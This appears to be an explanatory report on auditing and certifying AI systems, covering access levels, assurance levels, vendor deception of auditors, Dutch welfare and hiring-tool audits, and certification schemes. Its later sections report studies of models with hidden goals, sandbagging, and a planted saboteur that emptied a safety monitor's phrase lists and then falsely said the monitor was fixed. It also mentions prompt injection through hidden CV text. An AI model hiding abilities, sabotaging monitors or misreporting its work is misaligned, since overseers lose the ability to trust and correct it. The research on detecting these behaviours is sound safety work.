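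Even this modest result depends on two assumptions. The tests must be independent, and 3,000 copies of one CV with different names are closer to one test of the tool than to 3,000. The test inputs must also resemble the inputs the tool will meet, so clean results on applications for warehouse jobs don't show how it handles applications for nursing jobs. The second assumption fails completely under attack, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may need only one that works. For these reasons, Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

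Grey-box access makes the search for faults more efficient. If the auditors can see the probability of each possible output, they can tell when a small change to a request makes a forbidden answer slightly more likely, and keep changing the request in that direction.

White-box access lets auditors calculate the direction instead of estimating it. They do this using gradients, which show how the output would respond to each small change inside the model. The resulting attacks on language models often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 began as white-box attacks on open models. Auditors can also alter a model's internal signals directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger through ordinary inputs.

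White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose auditors worry that a chatbot tells users what they want to hear about politics. Besides comparing many conversations, which is all they could do from outside, they can check whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal signals if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. White-box auditors can also fine-tune the model (give it a short round of extra training) to find out whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back. In some studies, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

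Outside-the-box access (to code, data and records) lets auditors trace a fault to a human decision. It is also the only way to find risks unrelated to the model's behaviour, such as the use of copyrighted training data.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody had managed a thorough analysis of a large model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Output tests give concrete evidence about the particular system, work on any type of model and carry less risk of leaks, whereas an auditor who reads only code and records never sees the system behave. The two papers are compatible. Output tests are necessary and may be enough for a low-stakes system, but they cannot rule out a rare, serious failure.

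### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditor had to take on trust. They estimated the readiness dates in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chains of thought and output scores; a few internal documents | Own tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Achievable now |
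| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that audited and deployed models match | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | Continuous automated monitoring, study of model internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
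| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites, for several independent teams | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, and can catch glaring gaps but not concealment. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch sloppiness or a selective choice of favourable results, but still assumes that the unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones. AAL-3 is meant to expose most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 is modelled on the verification of arms-control treaties and is for readers who suspect the company of cheating at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need AAL-4 audits to check each other's compliance with shared safety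 standards.

The level describes how strong the evidence is, not how safe the system is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's four-company pilot covered internal use across each company, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but its assessment window was only a month, well short of what AAL-2 requires.

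### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole from a part.

- *Portfolio blindness* is auditing the most visible system and assuming the others are like it. An AI company might have a carefully guarded public chatbot and also a custom version for one large customer with fewer restrictions, which the auditors never see.
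- *Configuration drift* happens when the system changes around an unchanged model. The ranking tool's vendor could relax a filter or connect a new data source the week after the audit, and the report would then describe a product that no longer exists.
- *Non-compositional safety* means that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet carry out the same project when other software splits it into a long series of innocent-looking steps. It can also work the other way, since strong outside controls can keep a worrying model safe.
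- *Boundary mismatch* is a security error. A company may protect its public service very well and its stored model weights badly. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditors tested. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen from them.

Auditors need to know which other models exist, how the company has connected them to other software, and who can change the settings, which they cannot learn by running more tests on one model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what pressure they were under, helps auditors judge how much to trust it.

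Whole-company audits take much longer, and most buyers of a hiring tool do not need them. These audits matter most for companies whose internal systems could do serious harm before any customer sees them.

### When the auditors see a different system

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A company could deceive AI auditors in the same way, which Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss as the "Volkswagen problem" in a conversation published by Lawfare. Regulators have already faced something similar. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta found out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Meta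 ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what came up, so the regulators' searches looked clean even though Meta had not introduced systematic filtering of scams.

A vendor can cheat on a fairness test by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends 400 applications, half from women and half from men, and the tool's selection rates for the two groups differ by one percentage point more than the auditor allows. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the vendor can pass by changing two answers. Godinot and colleagues show that, in general, the vendor must change at least (*d* − *ε*) × *n*ₘᵢₙ answers, where *d* is the true gap, *ε* the permitted gap and *n*ₘᵢₙ the size of the smaller group. The vendor therefore needs to change fewer answers when the audit includes fewer members of a minority.

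One defence is to include canaries, which are test cases whose real answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the vendor changes *m* of *n* answers and cannot recognise the *k* canaries, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ. With 20 canaries and 400 answers, the chance is about 10% if the vendor changes two answers and 64% if it changes 20. Godinot and colleagues therefore try to force the vendor to change more answers by making it answer a much larger set of cases. A cryptographic technique lets the auditor retrieve the answers it wants without revealing which they are. If the auditor's 400 cases were hidden among 40,000, a vendor that changed 200 answers would hit two of the auditor's cases on average, but fewer than two about 40% of the time. To be confident of passing, it would have to change many more, and each one might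 be a canary. The protocol assumes a regulator with the power to impose it.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines a different defence, in which auditors compare the answers with what they already know about the right ones. This works only while the company does not know exactly what the auditors know.

A company can also swap the whole model, perhaps to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution, and its examples include serving a smaller model from the same family or a compressed copy of the advertised one. Auditors can look for statistical signs of substitution in the answers, but according to *API-TAIL* (2026), the hard case is a provider that uses the cheaper model for only a small share of requests. Existing tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider that changes its deployment, because they compare the service with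 the advertised model in one fixed configuration, according to *CertClaim* (2026).

Stronger remedies require the provider to prove what it ran. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small share of requests with verifiable computation, a cryptographic method of confirming that a machine performed a particular calculation. In experiments, this reduced the service's throughput by less than 1%. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit inside secure hardware that isolates and encrypts the work. The hardware produces a signed record for a public registry, so users can verify that they are dealing with the audited model. The prototype used Llama-3.1, an open model. Users have to trust the maker of the hardware, and a proof that covers only the model would not reveal that the provider had relaxed a filter. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers have done little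 work on detecting from outside whether a system's filters or standing instructions have changed.

They also suggest simpler measures: companies should agree not to look at auditors' test questions or train on them, auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, and whistleblower rewards could encourage employees to report hidden systems. None of these measures addresses sandbagging, where the model itself recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. At AAL-2, auditors would use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging.

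### Secrets, security, speed and scarce experts

Companies object that deep access exposes their trade secrets. Google lobbied against such access in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and reply that financial auditors routinely handle secrets under confidentiality clauses, formal training and the threat of penalties. They add that AI developers already accept a similar risk when they hire researchers from one another. Their argument is persuasive for code and business records, but it depends on professional rules that AI auditors mostly do not have yet.

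Audits need security measures because a leaked model is a danger to the public as well as a commercial loss. Even if auditors work remotely and never receive the weights, some intermediate calculations might let them reconstruct parts of the model. Working on-site reduces that risk. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried out a software system that protects the model from the evaluators and the tests from the company, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

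AI companies have recently begun arranging on-site access for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Both companies granted access voluntarily, and the teams' publications will show more clearly how much they can see.

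Embedded auditors also help with the complaint that findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with a thorough look at governance once or twice a year, a review after each major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the system's behaviour and settings. Every conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse when one of them changed. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should count. In the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko raises the problem that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Monitoring does not solve this, because even an auditor with full access can miss a new dangerous ability if the tests are out of date.

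The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of those who do own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues propose putting a lead auditor in charge of specialist subcontractors, limiting recent employees of AI companies to narrow technical roles, training academics to do some of the work, automating what they can, and introducing formal accreditation. These measures would take time to produce many more auditors, and for now the same few are used repeatedly. METR, for example, ran the four-company pilot, has the embedded team at Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors.

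## What have in-depth expert audits found?

In-depth expert audits have found biased welfare decisions, weak security controls and gaps in how hiring software treats minority applicants. Some findings have been favourable, but these are harder to interpret because most cover less than a reader might assume. The cases here come from the Dutch government, American hiring software and experiments on large language models, including some that researchers sabotaged to test the auditors.

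### Nine Dutch government algorithms

Over six years, Dutch officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that created risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Also in 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the government carries out its policies, found that the government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms. The Court drew one up in consultation with government organisations and then applied it to nine algorithms, each at a different organisation.

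The Court explains in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that it picked the nine algorithms itself, looking for systems with a large effect on the public and a high risk of irresponsible use. This made it hard for an agency to put forward only its best-run system. Some of the nine did simple jobs, such as sending traffic fines to the right address. Others partly decided who received housing benefit or who was medically fit to drive.

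Three of the nine systems, including the driving-fitness system, met every basic requirement. Many of the failures at the others were mundane. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs, and could not check for itself whether the algorithm judged them correctly. If the algorithm rejected more photographs of people with dark skin, for example, the office might not have known.

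The Court found that the police used a system to forecast where and when incidents are likely, and did not check it for bias. The lack of a check is a serious failing for a policing tool, but the Court did not establish that the forecasts were biased.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. It also warned that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

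In October 2024 the Court reported that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them (DutchNews, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). Only 5% were in the official register. These figures don't show whether the six failing algorithms had improved, but the 2022 audit had clearly not made risk assessments routine.

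### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid another scandal when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would take over caseworkers' decisions about which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, but left out gender, nationality and age. The city also chose a type of model that lets people inspect how it calculates scores.

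The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But the Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, asked the city to stop in 2022, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In January 2023 the news organisation Lighthouse Reports requested the model's code and documents under public-records law, and the city complied immediately. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists designed their own tests, which the city ran on the real data before sending back the totals. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which Lighthouse Reports published with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, describes eight months of this work.

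The totals for the city's first version of the model show why "unbiased" is a slippery audit criterion. These are the figures for every 100 applicants in each group, rounded:

| | Without Dutch citizenship | With Dutch citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53 | 35 |
| Flagged wrongly | 18 | 14 |
| Did not warrant investigation | 40 | 53 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |
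| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 44% | 26% |

By the last measure, foreign applicants who had done nothing wrong were far more likely to face an investigation than Dutch ones. But when the model flagged someone, it was more often wrong about Dutch citizens. If the true rate of faulty applications differs between two groups, improving one of these measures generally makes another worse. The city chose to equalise the second row so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations.

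To do this, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to applications from people of non-Western nationality that had warranted investigation, and more weight to those that had not. It did the reverse for people of Western nationality. Most of the gap disappeared on earlier applications. The city then wrote in the public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at picking out applications to investigate.

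Neither claim held up when the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications between June and August 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than foreigners, the opposite of the first version's bias. The model also led to more investigations than the old process and was hardly any better at finding faulty applications. The city ended the pilot that November.

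Lighthouse Reports had a likely explanation for the extra investigations but not for the reversed bias. More than half of the past cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the city had probably set the score for triggering an investigation too low. The journalists also found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not tested for, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap.

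Their access was limited, and the city could have sent false totals, although Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this and the figures largely matched internal reports. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Even so, the case is strong evidence that expert approval before launch cannot replace a trial on live cases. It is also a rare case in which the audited organization had measured bias in the human decisions its system was meant to improve on. Amsterdam's caseworkers were themselves more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens, and the city went back to relying on them.

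### Two hiring tools and the questions nobody asked

pymetrics sold employers a screening tool built on twelve computer games. A client's best employees in a given job played the games, pymetrics trained a model to recognise their style of play, and applicants then played the same games for a score. The company said that every model it released met the four-fifths rule, with no impact ratio below 0.8. In 2020 it paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to check this. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the arrangement and the results.

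The team took unusual care to protect its independence. pymetrics paid the university rather than the auditors, and paid in full before it saw the findings. The contract and budget are public. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. They received the source code, the working files from seven completed client projects and the full data for one of those projects.

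The pymetrics code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors also acted as a dishonest client and fed the system manipulated employee data, but never got a biased model past the check. However, they found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without running the bias test. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. Testing the tool's outputs would not have revealed this gap, because outputs don't show which steps an employee could skip.

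The auditors agreed not to examine whether the games measure anything relevant to job performance. They also agreed to accept the company's choice of fairness rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. Without that last test, an audit can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool passes 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. Overall, 50% of men and 40% of women pass, a ratio of 0.8, which satisfies the rule. The ratio of Black to white applicants' pass rates is also 0.8. But Black women pass only 0.6 times as often as each of the other three groups. New York's later law requires auditors to report results for such combinations.

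Wilson and colleagues disclose these exclusions. They also assumed that the code pymetrics showed them was the code it used in production, and watched a live demonstration to confirm this. Their audit is good evidence that pymetrics kept a specific promise in its standard process in the summer of 2020. Employers would need other evidence to know whether the tool picks good staff.

HireVue's audit had a similar scope problem, and the way the company publicised it made the problem worse. HireVue assesses applicants through recorded video interviews and games, and in 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the tool, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The auditors asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical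 candidates how the tool could fail. They also reviewed documents about how HireVue built and tested its models. They did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although HireVue said it had not limited their access.

This approach still led to a useful discovery. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue changed the software to score short answers and reported that the gap had closed. ORCAA accepted the company's word that it had made this and other fixes.

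ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that its review was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the use it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion but called the same case "a representative use case". Several magazines accused the company of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied that it had published the full report and stated the scope, and that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. Outsiders could spot the contradiction only because HireVue published the report, which was to its credit, but many buyers would have read only the press release.

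The audit also received some undeserved credit for HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis. HireVue announced both at the same time, and Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) linked them in its headline, but ORCAA recorded that the phase-out had begun before the audit.

### Testing auditors on planted faults

An ordinary audit can't show what the auditors missed, because nobody knows in advance what faults the system has. Researchers get around this with "auditing games", in which one team trains a model to have a known fault and another team looks for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden goal that it would not disclose. Three of the four teams found the goal.

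Anthropic later set the same puzzle for AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early theory, but the rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings. The agents succeeded largely because they had interpretability tools, which help an investigator read the model's internal signals, and a search engine for its training data. An outside auditor needs the company's cooperation to use either on a closed model, so this result supports the case for deep access. However, this result comes from one model, which Anthropic had also used to develop the agents, and that may have inflated the scores.

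Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested more models and got results that pointed partly the other way. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at what was wrong with each model. The success rates varied widely with the tools it had:

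| Tools given to the investigator | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that wrote varied prompts for the target to continue as raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that wrote opening words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the target's internal signals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

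Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped a little on the easier models and seldom on the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the investigator then failed to use. In some cases the investigator rarely used the tool, and in others it could not tell useful evidence from noise or did not form a hypothesis from it.

These results weaken the idea that more access automatically makes a better audit, but they don't show that ordinary customer access is enough. The best black-box tools did things that a normal chat window does not allow, such as dictating the start of the model's reply. None of the tools searched the training data, although searching it had been very useful in Anthropic's experiment. Human experts might also make better use of a model's internals than the AI investigator did.

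Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models were trained harder not to admit the behaviour. A high score on one kind of planted fault is therefore a poor predictor of whether an audit will find a real one.

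Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, is harder still to detect. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic asked a team of auditors to identify which of five models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors could not do this reliably. They misjudged most of the models and suspected some that were not sandbagging, even though they could read the models' internal signals and had 160 person-hours for the first round.

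In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example from the test brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this training to remove possible sandbagging before a test, rather than to detect it. This requires permission to train the model, which black-box access does not include. The experiment was small, and the faults may have been harder to find than natural ones because one team had designed them to fool the other.

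### Would an audit catch a saboteur before release?

Frontier companies already rely on audits like these when they decide that a model is safe to use. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models acting on their own and contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed the report independently. Part of the report's evidence was that Anthropic's own audits before each release had not found a model trying to sabotage the company, which is weak evidence if the audits would have missed such a model.

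Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of pre-deployment auditing in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One of the saboteurs, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the lists of suspicious phrases that the monitor searched for and then reported that the monitor was fixed. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations across the five models. A researcher who reviews such results for real releases then had two hours to review these, and he identified all five models correctly.

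The AI agent's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but that evidence got lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A company that read only the summary would have cleared those two, which matters for proposals to use automation to relieve the shortage of auditors.

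Treutlein and colleagues emphasise that they had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Together with the sandbagging experiment, their result suggests that current methods can catch a model that misbehaves openly but may well miss one that conceals what it can do. The audit was also internal, with more access than most outsiders get. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that most outside assessments of frontier AI still relied on public information and public products. When outside assessors got more access, the developer could strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels, as the highest level current practice reaches. An outside review at that level can't rule out concealment by the company or the model, even if it finds no problems.

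### Which findings reach the public

Companies decide whether most of these audits happen. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear what an audit might find. If it revealed a problem the company couldn't fix, the company could no longer claim ignorance. When audits do go ahead, confidentiality agreements almost always cover the reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, said she had turned down audits because companies demanded to review them before public release.

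The cases above fit this account. The Court of Audit chose its own subjects and reported to parliament, and two-thirds of the algorithms it audited failed. pymetrics and HireVue volunteered, and both got good results. But four cases are too few to prove a pattern. Both companies may also have been better than their rivals, since a company that expects a good result has more reason to volunteer.

Selective publication can distort the public record even if every auditor is honest. In a hypothetical market of 100 hiring tools, each from a different vendor, half have serious bias. If vendors publish audits of eight of the 50 good tools and only one of the 50 biased tools, eight of the nine published audits will be favourable. A buyer who reads all nine could wrongly conclude that bias is rare.

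A demonstrated fault is more informative than a favourable finding, because the fault is real however the audit came about. Amsterdam's pilot, for example, wrongly flagged women more often than men. Favourable findings would be more informative if companies had to announce each audit when they commissioned it, much as medical researchers register a trial before they begin. Outsiders could then see which audits were never published.

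## How does an AI system or company earn a certification label?

A company earns a certification label by passing an audit against a published standard, and must keep passing checks for as long as it displays the label. Buyers seldom see the audit report, so they have to rely on the standard and the auditor.

### The chain behind a label

Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The process runs like this:

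1. A scheme owner writes the standard. Here the owners are ISO and IEC, two non-profit bodies that do not certify anyone themselves.
2. An accreditation body examines and approves certifiers. ANAB does this in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands.
3. The vendor hires an accredited certifier, which audits it.
4. If the vendor meets the requirements, the certifier issues a certificate, and the vendor can advertise it.
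5. The certifier returns at set intervals for surveillance audits, which are shorter than the first one.
6. If the vendor stops meeting the standard and does not put things right, the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate.

Accreditation is the step buyers are most likely to overlook. Anyone can issue a certificate, and an unaccredited one may look just as official as an accredited one. Certifiers therefore advertise their accreditations. BSI, for example, lists approval from ANAB, RvA and UKAS for its ISO/IEC 42001 work.

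ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for certifiers of AI management systems. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it covers impartiality, conflicts of interest, financing and the AI knowledge that auditors need. Sensiba, an American certifier, dates ANAB's first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation to September 2024, so the earliest certifiers began work before these AI-specific rules existed. Others are still joining. In July, O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that one accounting firm had been accredited.

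### Certifying the company or certifying the product

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which a company runs its AI work. In Stage 1, the certifier reviews the vendor's documents to see whether the vendor is ready. In Stage 2, it checks whether staff follow those documents. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, puts Stage 2 at three to nine days or more. During that time, the auditors read documents, meet the people responsible for each control, and look at how the vendor monitors its systems, audits itself and corrects mistakes. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

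None of this establishes that a particular model works. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to identify its risks, decide what to do about them and track the results, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. For example, a vendor's policy might be to test for bias every quarter and refer any impact ratio below 0.8 to a committee. If the tool scores 0.6 and the committee approves and records a plan to retrain the model next year, the vendor has followed its policy. The certifier may well find nothing wrong, even though the tool still ranks women too low. Auditors also check only samples, because a few people can't inspect everything at a company with twenty models in nine days.

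The certificate still has some value because a vendor that holds one has probably run a bias test. The ICO's auditors could not assume that about the recruitment tools they examined. The certificate also remains valid when the vendor replaces the model, because it covers procedures.

Product certification provides more information about the tool itself, but a new version can make the certificate obsolete. The American safety-testing company UL certifies AI products. According to a blog post by AI CERTs, a training company, applicants give UL architecture diagrams, source code and data from the field, and UL's staff review documents, watch demonstrations and visit sites. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance, but UL can suspend it if the product changes.

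Product standards are harder to write, because somebody has to decide what counts as good enough. For *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) interviewed 14 experts, most of them from industry, about what a fairness certificate for language software should cover. Nine said that the meaning of fairness depends on the use. Five favoured some version of counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's result stay the same if only their sex or ethnicity were different. Four preferred conditional statistical parity, which requires groups to do equally well after the auditor allows for legitimate differences such as qualifications. A tool can satisfy one definition and fail the other. The interviews produced six broad groups of criteria with 18 subdivisions, many of which concern how the developer documents, plans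 and governs its work. Management-system certificates probably spread first partly because people who disagree about the right impact ratio can still agree that a company should measure it.

### Malta's state certificate

Malta tried to certify the system and the organisation together through a public body, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which issued guidelines for AI certification in 2019. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) call the result the first national scheme of its kind. Several of them worked for the authority, including its chair and chief executive, so they were describing the scheme as insiders.

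The applicant wrote a "blueprint" describing in detail what the system did, which AI techniques it used, what its limits were and how its maker prevented bias. If the authority accepted the application, the applicant chose an auditor from those the authority had approved. The auditor checked the code against the blueprint, and the authority then decided whether to issue the certificate. The scheme also had 63 controls, covering matters such as fairness and human autonomy, and applicants had to justify leaving any out.

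Ellul and colleagues acknowledge that code review is limited for AI because, with many techniques, people can understand the code without knowing what the system has learned. Malta therefore required safeguards that would keep working after the audit. A "harness" monitored inputs and outputs and reacted when they went outside limits stated in the blueprint. A "forensic node" logged the system's behaviour in real time. A technical administrator had to be able to stop the system or restore an older model. In the ranking tool, the harness might raise an alarm if the share of women in the top hundred fell below a stated figure, and an investigator could use the logs to reconstruct what had happened.

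The blueprint also included a plain-English description for users, which took legal precedence if the certified system behaved differently. This discouraged the vendor from exaggerating, but it also encouraged the vendor to promise as little as the 63 controls allowed.

A first certificate required a "Type 1" audit of whether the system worked as described. Renewal every two years required a "Type 2" audit, which also used live data and records of operation, and any material change to the system called for a follow-up audit. Certification was voluntary unless another authority demanded it. Ellul and colleagues give two examples of demand, but both were compulsory and neither was mainly about AI. Malta's financial regulator required the authority's audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and its health authority required one for the national Covid-19 tracing app. These examples are weak evidence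 that AI developers wanted the certificate for its own sake.

### AIUC-1 and the certification of agents

AIUC-1 is a newer, commercial scheme for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. One danger it addresses is prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in text that the agent will read. For example, a job applicant might add white text to the white background of a CV, telling the ranking tool to place them first.

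The vendor first chooses which agent to certify. AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's controls and helps close them. The whole assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside auditor collects the other evidence and writes the report. After that, AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor reviews the controls every year. Quarterly testing suits agents better than yearly testing because their makers change them often.

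KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its products, aIQ Capture, had passed after more than 900 tests for problems such as invented facts and prompt injection. These tests provide much more evidence about a product than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. But even if all 900 had been for the same fault and none had found it, they would rule out only failure rates above about 3/900, or one in 300. AIUC divided the tests among several faults, so there is less evidence about each one.

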